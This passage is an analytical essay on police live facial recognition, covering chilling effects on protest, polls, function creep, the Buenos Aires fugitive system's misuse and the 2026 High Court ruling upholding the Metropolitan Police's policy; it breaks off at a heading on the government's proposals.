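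A live facial recognition camera may add little to the chilling effect at a march, because police already routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage with retrospective facial recognition. Retrospective search is arguably the greater threat to a protester worried about her employer or her immigration status, because it can reveal who attended, while live cameras can only pick out people already on a watchlist. But she may not distinguish between the two, and a sign announcing facial recognition could make her think about both.

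Silkie Carlo, who brought the case against the Met with Shaun Thompson, told the court that she has avoided protests and public events where the force used live facial recognition, according to the media law blog Inforrm. Her account describes actual behaviour, but she is the director of Big Brother Watch. She knows more about the cameras than almost anyone they scan, and she may stay away partly on principle. Refusing to be scanned is a change in behaviour, though not quite the fearful silence that the German judges described.

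Both sides accepted that the cameras interfered with free expression and assembly as well as private life, so the court did not have to decide what her experience proved. It considered only whether the policy, which tells officers to take account of any deterrent effect on protest, was clear enough. The European Court of Human Rights had already dealt with a much worse case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which police used facial recognition against a man who had protested peacefully and alone.

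Hungary shows how a government can exploit the definition of a chilling effect. In March 2025 its parliament changed the law on assemblies to target Budapest Pride, letting police ban events that broke a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to minors. Anyone who attended a banned event could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them. In practice this meant comparing pictures of the crowd with official photographs, which is closer to retrospective than to live recognition.

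So under Hungarian law, the cameras only deterred people from committing an offence. If "lawful" meant whatever a parliament allows, a government could ban the march, and deterring people from it would no longer count as a chilling effect. The definition works only if it covers acts that human rights law protects, even if national law bans them.

More than 100,000 people joined the Budapest march on 28 June 2025 despite the threat, by most estimates the largest crowd in its history. The police had banned it, but the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared it a city event. A Pride march in the city of Pécs also went ahead in October despite a ban. The police announced in July that they would not fine those who had marched in Budapest, but prosecutors pursued the organisers and charged Karácsony in January 2026.

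Many of the marchers in Budapest probably came because of the ban. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to do something because somebody has tried to stop you. Festic and colleagues think it may explain why a few participants in their experiment became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. But a crowd can grow while the people with most to lose stay away. A gay teacher in a small town whose school did not know he was gay risked much more than the fine facing a straight couple who came to defy the government. The larger crowd does not show that people like him felt able to go.

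### People who feel safer

Cameras might also encourage some people to go out. A woman who avoids the town centre after dark because men have harassed her there is already giving up a lawful activity out of fear. If she goes back because police are finding violent offenders, she has gained a freedom, and an account of how the cameras affect behaviour has to include that gain. About half of the Londoners in the ethics panel's survey thought police use of the technology would make them feel safer.

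This claim needs the same kind of evidence as the critics' claim. Feeling safer is an attitude, as is disliking the cameras, and no published figures show that more people visit Croydon in the evening than before the pilot. The police could find out quite cheaply by using automatic counters to record how many people use the high street and the side streets with the cameras on and off. If numbers fell on the high street and rose by a similar amount on the side streets when the cameras were on, that would suggest people were making a detour. The counts would not show who had left and who had come back, so the police would also need to interview young people, women and people from local mosques and churches.

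### What the polls asked

Both sides in Britain cite opinion polls, but the polls asked about different things. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, puts support among Londoners at around 80 per cent. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* (2026) cites a July 2026 Deltapoll survey in which more people opposed the current use than supported it.

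| What people were asked about | Answer | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Whether police use of live facial recognition is acceptable (London, 2019) | 57% yes | London Policing Ethics Panel |
| Whether it is acceptable to search for serious offenders (same survey) | 83% yes | London Policing Ethics Panel |
| Support for its use (London, 2026; no question quoted) | around 80% | Rowley, in Computer Weekly |
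| Scanning people in high streets and town centres, with no imminent threat (July 2026) | more oppose than support | Liberty |
| Using it only once laws are in place (same survey) | 41% agree | Liberty |
| Whether it is a step towards a surveillance society (2026) | 66% of Londoners agree | Face Int, in Computer Weekly |

In the 2019 survey, naming serious offenders raised acceptance by 26 points. A more recent survey for the Mayor's office, which the Met has cited, has a similar slant because its question was about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Neither survey describes the watchlists very well, as the largest group of people arrested in London are wanted by a court, sometimes for minor offences. Liberty's question probably lowers acceptance, because a phrase such as "no imminent threat" invites an objection. The 41 per cent who want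 laws first are not opponents, and many would presumably accept the cameras under the statute the government has promised.

Face Int sells facial recognition, so it had no commercial incentive to find that two thirds of Londoners see the technology as a step towards a surveillance society. However, it surveyed 2,000 adults across the UK, and only about 260 of them lived in London if the sample matched the population. The finding is compatible with Rowley's. If both figures are right, at least 46 per cent of Londoners support the police's use of the technology and also think it leads towards a surveillance society.

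## When a search becomes constant monitoring

Face Int did not ask the people it surveyed what a surveillance society would look like. A police van scanning one street for an afternoon does not create such a society. At the other extreme, a French Gendarmerie colonel quoted by Big Brother Watch described a system of "permanent and universal" identity checks. British deployments lie between the two, and the police are extending them.

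### Five dimensions

A search begins with somebody the police want to find, and it ends when they find that person or give up. Constant monitoring has no such end, because the police can keep checking people's faces as they go about their lives without needing a new reason each day.

How far a deployment has moved from a search towards constant monitoring depends on five things. The first is how long the cameras run and how often the police bring them back. The second is the area covered, since a camera on one corner captures a small part of anyone's day, while cameras at every station capture most journeys. The third is the watchlist, which may hold one missing child or everyone the police have ever photographed. The fourth is what the police keep about the people they scan, which may be nothing or a record of who passed and when. The fifth is whether someone who does not want to be scanned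 has another way to get where she is going.

The duration of scanning, the area covered and the lack of another route determine how much of a person's life the cameras capture. The watchlist and the records kept determine what the police learn from it. Constant monitoring in the full sense requires the cameras to capture much of people's lives and the police to learn much from it. Suppose cameras at every station in Britain scanned everyone, day and night, for one abducted child, and the software immediately deleted everyone else's template. The police would learn only that each of the millions of people scanned was not the child, so this would still be a search, though an enormous one. If police instead scanned one march for an hour against every passport photograph and kept the results, they would have a register of who attended, but they would have monitored one event, not people's daily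 lives.

The police could turn a search for a missing child into constant monitoring in an afternoon by loading a different watchlist, so equipment already in place is a concern even when they use it modestly.

### Four deployments compared

| | Police van | Croydon fixed cameras | Oxford Street, planned for December 2026 | Handheld devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One session of four or five hours | 24 sessions of about four hours in six months | While officers are present, with no announced ceiling on hours | Seconds |
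| Area | Part of one street | Both ends of a shopping street | A street with about 500,000 visitors a day, with other West End streets to follow | Wherever an officer goes |
| Watchlist | About 15,000 to 19,000 people in London | New list for each session | New list for each session | Images the police already hold |
| What police keep | No unmatched templates; video for up to 31 days | As for the van | As for the van, under current policy | Little public information in February 2026 |
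| Another route | The next street | Round the street, but not easily into it | Parallel streets, for people who are not going to the shops | None, but an officer has to pick the person out |

Live facial recognition from a van is the form closest to a search. Biometric Update reported that the Met used live facial recognition 160 times in 2024, for more than 800 hours in all, or about five hours each time. A force with only a few vans has to choose where to send them. This shortage has limited how much police use the technology, though nobody planned it that way, and the limit will weaken as the government pays for forty more vans.

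In Croydon, the Met fixed 15 cameras to street furniture, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. The cameras were at both ends of North End, a pedestrianised shopping street, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Each session lasted about as long as a session with a camera van. Someone who walked down North End every day could have passed working cameras on at most 24 of about 180 days, and on fewer if they sometimes walked there outside session hours.

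Critics call the Croydon cameras permanent, while the Metropolitan Police (the Met) calls them static and stresses that they are off unless officers are present. Both descriptions fit, because the cameras stay up between scanning sessions. But the Met could run them ten times as often without installing anything, so it is hard to predict from the hardware how much scanning will follow. When the pilot ended, the Met said it would keep using the cameras as part of its regular deployments.

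The word "permanent" is also disputed on Oxford Street. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, collects several October reports that describe the cameras due there in December as permanent. When the Metropolitan Police announced static cameras for the West End and Soho in June, it said they "will not be permanent in any one location" because officers would move them as crime moved. For shoppers, how often a camera is running and whether they can shop there without passing it matter more than whether the same camera stays in place.

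About 500,000 people use Oxford Street every day, according to ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian agency report that relays Britain's Press Association. In one full day, cameras there could scan as many passers-by as the Croydon cameras did in six months. The Met also plans to extend static cameras across London from 2027. Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly: "To see a play, you must now pay with your privacy." That is too strong while the cameras run for a few hours at a time, because most theatregoers would never pass them. It would be fair if the police ran them every evening at the entrances to the theatre district.

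A check with a handheld device takes seconds and involves one person, but an officer can make it anywhere, and it compares the face with a far larger collection of pictures than a live watchlist. On 26 February 2026, after questions from Zoë Garbett, the Mayor of London confirmed a six-month trial of about 100 devices, costing some £763,000. The Met's website still stated that day that the force did not use the method, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The devices do not monitor crowds, but they could still make people less anonymous in them, particularly those whom officers stop more often. Garbett's statement cites Big Brother Watch research which found that police in South Wales were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people in this way.

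### The argument from function creep

No British police force has proposed comparing every face on every street with every photograph the state holds. Critics fear that this will happen anyway through function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. They argue that an installed system costs police little to extend, and that each new category of wanted person looks reasonable on its own. In their view, because nobody decides on the system's overall size, it can grow larger than the public would have accepted at the start.

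Police can expand watchlists and keep more records at little extra cost. They can add another thousand names without buying a camera, although the extra names bring more false alerts. Running the cameras for longer costs more, because an alert is of little use unless an officer is near enough to act on it, and officers are expensive. Remote monitoring in Croydon freed the vans for use elsewhere, but the Met still needed officers in the street for every session. The cost of officers has probably done more than any rule to keep the cameras off for most of the week.

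The line between a search and constant monitoring would disappear if the police stopped trying to catch people on the spot and instead recorded when and where people on a watchlist passed. British police already do something like this with cars, keeping records from number plate cameras for up to a year, including those of drivers nobody is looking for. A force that did the same with faces would need no officers in the street, and it could justify the change by saying it wanted to understand the movements of dangerous offenders.

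Outside funding also makes it cheaper for police to expand live facial recognition. New West End Company, which represents businesses around Oxford Street, welcomed the plan for static cameras and said it was exploring funding with the Met and others.

Defenders of each category on the watchlists, from murderers to missing adults, can point to somebody it would help. Photographs from passports and driving licences may come next. According to *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026), the government's consultation raised the possibility of letting police search them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises on how police use such systems.

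"Access to passport photographs" could mean two things. If a missing woman has never been arrested, there is no custody photograph of her, so officers might add her passport picture to the list. Or they might compare passers-by with the entire passport database, which could let them name most of the people in the street. If a law permitted the first use without ruling out the second, a later change of settings could extend the search to the whole database.

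Live facial recognition can also expand when a new agency adopts it. Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that deals with people in the country unlawfully, has written its own procedure for the technology, which confines the cameras to UK ports "for the proof of concept". This limits the area covered, but only for the trial, and officials would have to decide what replaces the limit.

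Ministers and police chiefs usually announce their decisions to expand live facial recognition, but they make them one piece at a time. The government announced a fivefold increase in vans while it was still asking the public what the law should be, and Big Brother Watch complained that the expansion was a fait accompli. Biometric Update's *London Police facial recognition expansion casts wide net* reports that the Met's strategy is to take live recognition to every London borough while its trials of fixed cameras and handheld devices continue. None of these announcements included a maximum number of streets or hours.

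The argument describes a pressure to loosen limits, which people can resist. It would also apply to fingerprint files, yet these have grown for more than a century without leading to universal fingerprinting in Britain. Whether the limits hold depends on who can notice when they slip, and whether that person can act.

### Buenos Aires

In April 2019 the government of Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to catch fugitives. The system, known by its Spanish initials SRFP, linked about 300 cameras to CONARC, the national database of people wanted by the courts. It covered the three main railway stations and the underground, which carried more than 1.3 million passengers a day, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. Many commuters therefore had no practical way to avoid the cameras.

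On paper, the law let police use the system only to look for people listed in CONARC or named in a court order. CONARC held up to 35,000 entries, or about 40,000 according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

The first problem was the quality of the wanted list. Human Rights Watch (2020) found typing errors, conflicting details and a three-year-old listed as wanted for aggravated robbery. The Japan Times (2024) reported that police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola in 2019 as he left a railway station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited. They had confused him with a suspect of the same name, and he spent about a week in custody. Perfect face-matching software could have led to the same arrest, because the warrant identified the wrong man.

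The city suspended the system in April 2020 because masks made it less effective. Later that year ODIA, an Argentine group that campaigns on law and technology, challenged it in court. The judge, Andrés Gallardo, visited the police surveillance centre, where the city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, assured him that the law allowed searches only for fugitives. The magazine WIRED obtained video of the exchange, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

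According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, Gallardo then compared the list of fugitives with the number of times the city had requested people's biometric data from the national identity registry. The two should have roughly matched if the city had looked only for fugitives, but the registry had received 9,392,372 requests, some of them from periods when the system was supposedly switched off. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023), a statement by a human rights organisation that took part in the case, puts the number of people covered by the requests at 7.5 million, which is more than twice the city's population.

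The often-quoted figure of nine million counts requests for data, not people the cameras searched for, and officials may have had other reasons for some of the requests. There is firmer evidence of misuse on a smaller scale: the court verified at least 15,459 search records in the facial recognition system for people who were not on the wanted list. The Japan Times reported that journalists, politicians and human rights activists may have been among those whose data the system collected. The city denied any abuse.

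The court could not establish who was responsible because seventeen administrator accounts had unrestricted access and nobody could tell who was using them. Somebody had also manually erased at least 356 search records, so the judges could not check whether those searches were lawful. The law required the city to register its surveillance systems and report each year to a special oversight committee, but almost two years after the launch, the city had done neither and the committee did not exist.

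A court order suspended the system in April 2022. The city then had Judge Gallardo removed from the case, but in September 2022 another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. An appeal court upheld her decision on 28 April 2023. Neither court banned the technology, and the appeal judges ruled that the city could restart the system once the oversight bodies were working, investigators had examined whether it affected some groups more than others, and the public had been told how it operated. In February 2024 a court held a hearing on these conditions, and in March the system was still suspended while the city pressed to bring it back.

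Buenos Aires closely fits the premise that adding a person takes little effort, since an operator needed only a request to the registry. The rest of the function creep argument fits less well, because nobody persuaded the public that one more category of wanted person was reasonable. The legal purpose never changed, and people inside the system ignored it. A strict rule on watchlists therefore did little good while nobody outside the police was checking them. The case is better evidence for outside checks than for a ban, because Gallardo exposed the abuse with a simple comparison of two counts held by different bodies.

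### Where the line moved back

The early history of Britain's DNA database looks like a textbook case of function creep. When the police opened the database in 1995, they had to destroy the sample of anyone a court acquitted. In 2000 the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction because the police should have destroyed the sample that led them to the suspect. Parliament responded in 2001 by letting police keep samples from people who were never convicted, and in 2003 it let them take samples from almost anyone they arrested for an offence that goes on police records. Each change had a respectable reason, but together they put a very large number of innocent people in the database.

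Two of those people took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. S. was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper after he and his partner reconciled. The police refused to destroy their fingerprints and DNA. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), all 17 judges found a violation of the right to private life and criticised the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep such records.

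The government first proposed to keep innocent people's profiles for several years. A new coalition government then passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which set much tighter limits. By the time those limits took effect in October 2013, the police had deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of innocent people and children. So function creep can be reversed, even after it has produced a large database that the police value. But the reversal took almost five years from the judgment, and it depended on two people who knew that the police held their data and could prove it. A passer-by has no such proof if the police delete their template at once, as Edward Bridges found.

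In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy of keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. Computer Weekly reports that police still hold such pictures. Webster writes that the retention of facial images has worried his predecessors too, and he wants the new law to give it a clear basis in statute. Parliament set deletion dates for DNA but not for photographs. Police draw their watchlists from these photographs, so they may still be able to add the face of someone they arrested by mistake years ago.

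Police sometimes tighten their own rules. In September 2024 the Met narrowed its policy on whom officers could put on a watchlist and where they could place the cameras, though no court had ordered it to. This suggests that such systems don't always expand, but a force that writes its own policy can also change it. Scanning also grew despite the narrower rules, from 160 deployments in all of 2024 to almost 300 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

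### What each brake holds back

Immediately deleting the facial data of unmatched people stops the police from building a history of where those people have been, which would be the most dangerous product of a citywide system. This protection is weaker while the police still hold the video. Deletion also does not limit how many streets the cameras cover or how long they run.

Capping the size of a watchlist limits the number of false alerts, but there also need to be limits on who can be on it. A list of 2,000 political activists would be far worse than a list of 17,000 people wanted by the courts.

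Expiry dates can limit how long the police search for someone, but only if they apply to each name, not just to the watchlist. The Met draws up each watchlist no more than 24 hours before a session and deletes it afterwards. This keeps officers from using an old list, but it doesn't limit how long they can look for any one person, because the same name can go on the next day's list. A stronger rule would set an expiry date for each name, after which an officer would have to give a new reason for listing that person. Cameras fixed to lampposts could have expiry dates too. If the Croydon cameras had been due to come down in March 2026 unless the council voted to keep them, someone outside the force would have had to look at the results first.

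Logs let others check whether the police have kept to the limits, though they do not directly limit any dimension. They need to record who added each name, on what ground and under whose authority, and no operator should be able to erase an entry. Buenos Aires had logs, but the seventeen anonymous accounts and the deletions made them far less useful.

When the Met destroys a watchlist after a session, it protects the people on it but also removes the evidence of who they were. An inspector who arrives a week later can't tell whether the list included somebody's former wife or a troublesome journalist. Police could give the watchdog a sealed copy of each list, with the reason for every name, to hold for perhaps a year. The copy would be one more file on thousands of people, but most of them are already in police records, and the police could not search the copy.

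An outside auditor can check every dimension, provided there is a rule to apply. Webster wants an independent regulator to inspect police forces and approve high-risk uses in advance. But an inspector could do little about the number of cameras in a city if no law limited it.

These safeguards do almost nothing to limit the area scanned or to ensure that people have another route. A force could delete every template at once, keep a short list, renew each name on time and log everything, and still scan people at every station and on every high street. To prevent that, Parliament or an elected local body could cap the hours of scanning in each borough each year, with an exception for emergencies such as an abducted child. Somebody would then have to decide on the total, which, according to the function creep argument, nobody will do.

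The law could also require police to leave an entrance unscanned at places people can't easily avoid, such as hospitals, courts and the main railway stations. A fugitive who knew about that entrance would use it. Missing most of the people on a Met watchlist might do little harm, because they aren't wanted for anything as serious as murder. Missing an abductor trying to leave the city with a child would be serious, so police would need the power to scan those entrances too for a day.

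## Legality: do the rules limit police discretion?

A limit on scanning hours or a ban on scanning a hospital entrance protects people only if the police have to follow it. Similarly, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law", and Articles 10 and 11 require restrictions on expression and assembly to be "prescribed by law". Holgate and Farbey record that both sides in Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's case against the Met agreed that the two phrases set the same test.

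### A question that comes before justification

To pass this test, a measure needs some basis in national law and must have the "quality of law", which means people must be able to find the rules, understand them, and foresee roughly when the state will use the power. They need not be able to predict whether the police will use it against them on a given day, since that would help fugitives stay away. The rules must prevent arbitrary use. Lord Sumption, then a Supreme Court judge, explained in a 2019 case about criminal records that the scope of a power must not depend on "the will of those who apply it".

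Judges consider legality before they ask whether the interference is justified. If a measure fails the legality test, the state has violated the right, however good its reasons were. This order makes sense because judging proportionality means weighing how much a measure interferes with the right against what it achieves, and a court can hardly do that if the power has no defined limits.

Lord Sumption pointed out that a rule requiring officials to act in every case may be disproportionate, even though it leaves them no discretion to abuse. The legality test protects people from arbitrary scanning, but it would not stop an Act of Parliament that ordered police to scan everyone at every station, all day, because the Act's effects would be foreseeable.

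English judges usually explain the difference between acceptable and arbitrary powers with two stop-and-search cases. The first concerned the Terrorism Act 2000, which let officers in certain areas search people without suspecting them of anything. The House of Lords upheld this power, in a ruling that included Lord Bingham's much-quoted warning against officials acting on whim or caprice. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Gillan v. United Kingdom* (2010), because an officer could act on a hunch. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power to search for knives without suspicion. Whoever authorised those searches needed evidence of a danger, and had to define the area, limit the time and record the reasons.

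The test also becomes stricter as the intrusion grows. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition between a police database of photographs and notes, which needs less precise rules, and the storage of fingerprints and DNA, which needs more precise ones.

### What South Wales Police got wrong

South Wales Police lost that case mainly because its rules did not settle who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The force's documents named suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people, which the judges regarded as objective categories. But the documents also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", and an officer could have included almost anybody under that description. The force had no criteria at all for where to use the cameras. Data protection law did not fill the gap, since it required only that a deployment be necessary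 for a proper policing purpose.

The force also lost on two grounds unrelated to the quality of law. Data protection law required it to assess the risks to people's rights beforehand, and in its assessment the force wrongly assumed that the scheme did not infringe the right to private life. Equality law required it to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It had not done so, and the supplier would not disclose its training data. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

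The Court of Appeal declined to write better rules itself. In the High Court, Edward Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, had suggested limiting the cameras to airports, large gatherings and similar places, listing only serious criminals, and requiring reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people police sought would be there. According to Holgate and Farbey, neither court thought the Convention required any of these limits. A force could comply by writing its own clear criteria, even if they were broad.

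### The Met's three permitted uses

The Met rewrote its policy in 2024. It had decided on 14 March to review it, ten weeks before Thompson and Carlo filed their claim but only three weeks after officers stopped Thompson. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* nevertheless presents the new version as a result of the legal challenge. After the claim was filed, the Met accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended.

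The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The Met then paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old rules and continued only against the new policy. The High Court therefore never decided whether the February deployment was lawful.

That policy permits live facial recognition for three uses: policing two kinds of hotspots, protecting events or important sites, and acting on specific intelligence.

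| Use | What officers must show | Where the cameras may go | Met deployments, January to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | The area is in the top quarter locally for crime, or for how fast crime is rising | In the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres | about 280 |
| Missing person hotspot | Missing people are likely to be there | As for a crime hotspot | none |
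| Protective security | The site is critical national infrastructure, or the event is public and intelligence points to a threat | Within about 300 metres, or at the nearest practicable transport access points | 15 |
| Specific intelligence | A person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be there | That location | none |

Nearly all the Met's scanning therefore depends on the definition of a crime hotspot, and Squires concentrated on it in court.

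### Who can be on the list

At a crime hotspot, the local police command may list people it suspects of the offences common in that area. The policy lets it choose from eleven groups of offences, including theft, drugs, fraud and immigration offences. Officers may also list anyone the Met suspects of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders whom several agencies supervise together to protect the public.

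Missing people are not among these categories. Officers can add missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime to a watchlist at a crime hotspot only if specific intelligence suggests they are likely to be in the area. A man who missed his hearing for shoplifting can therefore be on the watchlist at any crime hotspot in London, while a child abducted two hours ago can be on it only where police have such intelligence about her. Her abductor could be on every watchlist if police had a picture. These priorities are strange for a technology that ministers defend by citing missing children, but the rule is clear, as the legality test requires.

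The list for public events may likewise include anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000, even if police do not currently suspect that person of anything. The Act covers both people who plan attacks and people who display a sign in support of a banned organisation. Holgate and Farbey wrote that nobody could challenge this part of the policy as unclear.

### A grid of hexagons

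To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres between opposite corners. Analysts score every hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused, as measured by an index developed at Cambridge, and the number of days on which crimes occurred. They then adjust each score to reflect those of the surrounding hexagons, so that a cluster of robberies just across a boundary still counts.

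A hexagon is a hotspot if it ranks in the top quarter for its command unit, one of the areas into which the Met divides London. Each hexagon covers about ten hectares, so the force's territory contains roughly 15,000, of which some 3,800 are hotspots.

This ranking is a sensible way to decide where to send a limited number of vans, but it is a weak limit on where they may go. Even in the safest part of London, a quarter of the hexagons will always qualify, and if crime halved everywhere, the number of hotspots would stay the same. The policy's wording may allow even more hotspots, because an area can qualify either by its crime rate or by how fast crime there is rising. If the two top quarters did not overlap, half of London would be a hotspot.

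### How much of London qualifies

Squires argued that the police could choose almost any busy place in the city. To support this, the claimants commissioned Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to estimate how much of London the policy covered. He estimated that it covered 85 per cent of London, with 47 per cent inside crime hotspots and another 38 per cent counted as access routes.

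Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and for police chiefs nationally, replied that Utley had counted back gardens, private buildings and the Thames, and had treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. The Met's own analysts found that hotspots covered 25 per cent of London, or 7.6 per cent counting only the places where cameras could stand. Utley then repeated his calculation for roads and paths alone and got 62 per cent.

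Much of the gap between 7.6 and 62 per cent comes from dividing by different totals. The Met compared the usable parts of hotspots with the whole surface of London, including the river, where cameras could not stand. For a pedestrian, the share of streets matters more than the share of land. On the Met's figures, cameras could stand on about 30 per cent of hotspot land. If that proportion is similar elsewhere, about a quarter of the places in London where cameras could stand are in a hotspot, before counting access routes.

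These figures do not show that police could choose almost any busy place, because the claimants' solicitors had not asked Utley to study how many people use each area. Chiswick accepted that crime and crowds often go together, but gave examples of busy places that are not hotspots, including Blackfriars station, Tate Modern, Knightsbridge and Tower Bridge. The Met had also scanned in quieter hotspots such as Thornton Heath, where its cameras recorded about nine faces a minute, compared with about 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush.

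The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because they thought a policy could be lawful even if it covered most of London, and arbitrary even if it covered very little. This follows from the legality test, but it means the test cannot be used to determine how much of the city a scheme like this covers, which is the most obvious question for the public.

### Why the judges upheld the policy

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, mainly because the rules on purpose, people and place apply together. An officer who has found a hotspot must still build a list from the permitted categories, apply in writing, and persuade an authorising officer that the deployment is proportionate. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes these limits as "clear, interlocking and cumulative". South Wales Police had no comparable limits in 2017.

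Squires objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which sounded like the hunch the European court had condemned in *Gillan*. The judges read the phrase to mean the knowledge of the whole force, which officers must use to answer a specific question about crime levels in a specific area. They also noted that, unlike in *Bridges*, Squires had not suggested any particular safeguard that the policy lacked.

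His better argument was that the people on the watchlist need not have any connection to the place where police use the cameras. Police could look in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges found a link for suspects in local types of crime and for some people under court orders. But Anya Proops, the Met's barrister, accepted that there was none for serious criminals, people wanted by the courts or offenders under joint supervision. People wanted by the courts are the largest group the cameras find.

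The judges answered that if a list could be used to find some people, adding others to it made the scan no more intrusive for everyone else. A longer list doesn't increase the number of faces scanned, but the laboratory figures the judges cited show that the number of people wrongly flagged rises roughly in proportion to the list's length.

Holgate and Farbey also relied on the proportionality part of the policy. It tells authorising officers to consider less intrusive methods, to treat clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive, and to take account of any chilling effect on protest. It also tells them that a deployment is harder to justify the more people it affects. The Court of Appeal was not willing to go that far in 2020. Squires said these instructions restated the law, but the judges thought they gave officers practical guidance and so limited their discretion.

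The guidance is good on paper, but a senior officer of the force that wants to use the cameras applies it. Whether it restrains police depends on how often authorising officers refuse applications. The judges cited no figures on refusals, and did not need to, because the claim concerned the policy's wording rather than how officers applied it.

The judges also set aside evidence that the Met may have used identical watchlists in different parts of London. They accepted that two lists with thousands of names each were unlikely to be exactly the same length by coincidence. But the claimants had not made this part of their formal case, and the judges considered it a question of how police applied the policy.

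The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, asked the court to treat live facial recognition as more intrusive than judges had in 2020, which would have required more precise rules. Holgate and Farbey saw no significant change in the technology and added that the police have no interest in the data of passers-by except by mistake. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had taken the opposite view of number plate checks in 2018.

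### What the court did not decide

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses how many questions the narrow claim left open. The biggest is whether scanning millions of people is necessary and proportionate. Squires told the court that his clients were not raising this, possibly because in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal had called the effect on a passer-by negligible, while he had won on the quality of law.

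The claimants tried to raise permanent cameras, but Holgate and Farbey refused to consider where such systems might lead because that would involve speculation. A citywide network was hypothetical, but the Croydon cameras had been running since October 2025, three months before the hearing. The policy's location rules are the same for a van that leaves after five hours and a camera fixed to a lamppost, so a future claimant could argue that fixed cameras need their own rules.

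The claimants also did not challenge the choice of the top quarter, the Met's basic power to use the technology, or its compliance with data protection law. Squires mentioned the risk that police would scan more in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found his argument too thin to rule on. They accepted, however, that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legality test.

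The ruling also covers only the Met. Every other force that uses live facial recognition needs rules that would pass the same test, and courts have not yet examined most of those rules.

Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal on the day of the judgment. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If he loses there, he could eventually take the case to the European court, which overruled the British judges on the same test in *Gillan*.

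### Can a police force write its own law?

British police use live facial recognition under their common law duty to prevent and detect crime. They need an Act of Parliament for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or searching a home, but the High Court decided in 2019 that scanning a face is not intrusive in that sense. The detailed limits come from each force's own policy. The European Convention on Human Rights allows this because rules need not be in a statute if they operate within a framework of law and can be enforced.

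Critics want Parliament to set the limits. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) says the technology has spread through police forces without any specific legislation. According to Computer Weekly, those who called for regulation include a House of Lords committee, two former biometrics commissioners and the barrister Matthew Ryder, who led an independent legal review.

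The strongest argument for their position comes from Lord Sumption's formula that the scope of a power must not depend on the will of those who apply it. It seems odd, then, that the police force applying the power can write, interpret and replace the rules. Big Brother Watch points out that until September 2024, the Met's policy allowed officers to add "associates" of people on a watchlist to the list. The force then removed that category, but it could restore it without a vote in Parliament. Forces can also set different limits, so a person's protection may change when she travels from one force's area to another.

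The police can reasonably argue that a published policy limits their discretion. It binds the officers who use the cameras, and English courts will hold a public body to its policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. The Court of Appeal showed in 2020 that judges will strike down a scheme with inadequate rules. A force can also revise its policy within months when it learns something, as the Met did after Thompson's stop, whereas Parliament may take years. The 2024 policy is also more detailed than most statutes, few of which would specify a radius of 300 metres.

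Both arguments are sound, but they concern different dangers. A published policy protects the public from an officer who puts his former wife on a watchlist or parks the van outside a mosque out of prejudice. It gives much less protection from a police force that openly adopts a carefully worded policy of scanning far more people. The judges in April considered only the first danger, and the claimants had conceded that the Met could adopt a policy.

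For years the Home Office called the existing framework "comprehensive", Computer Weekly reported. By November 2026, it was describing the framework as a "vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent laws. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) also argues for change, because the current rules give neither police officers nor the public enough confidence.

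### The government's proposals

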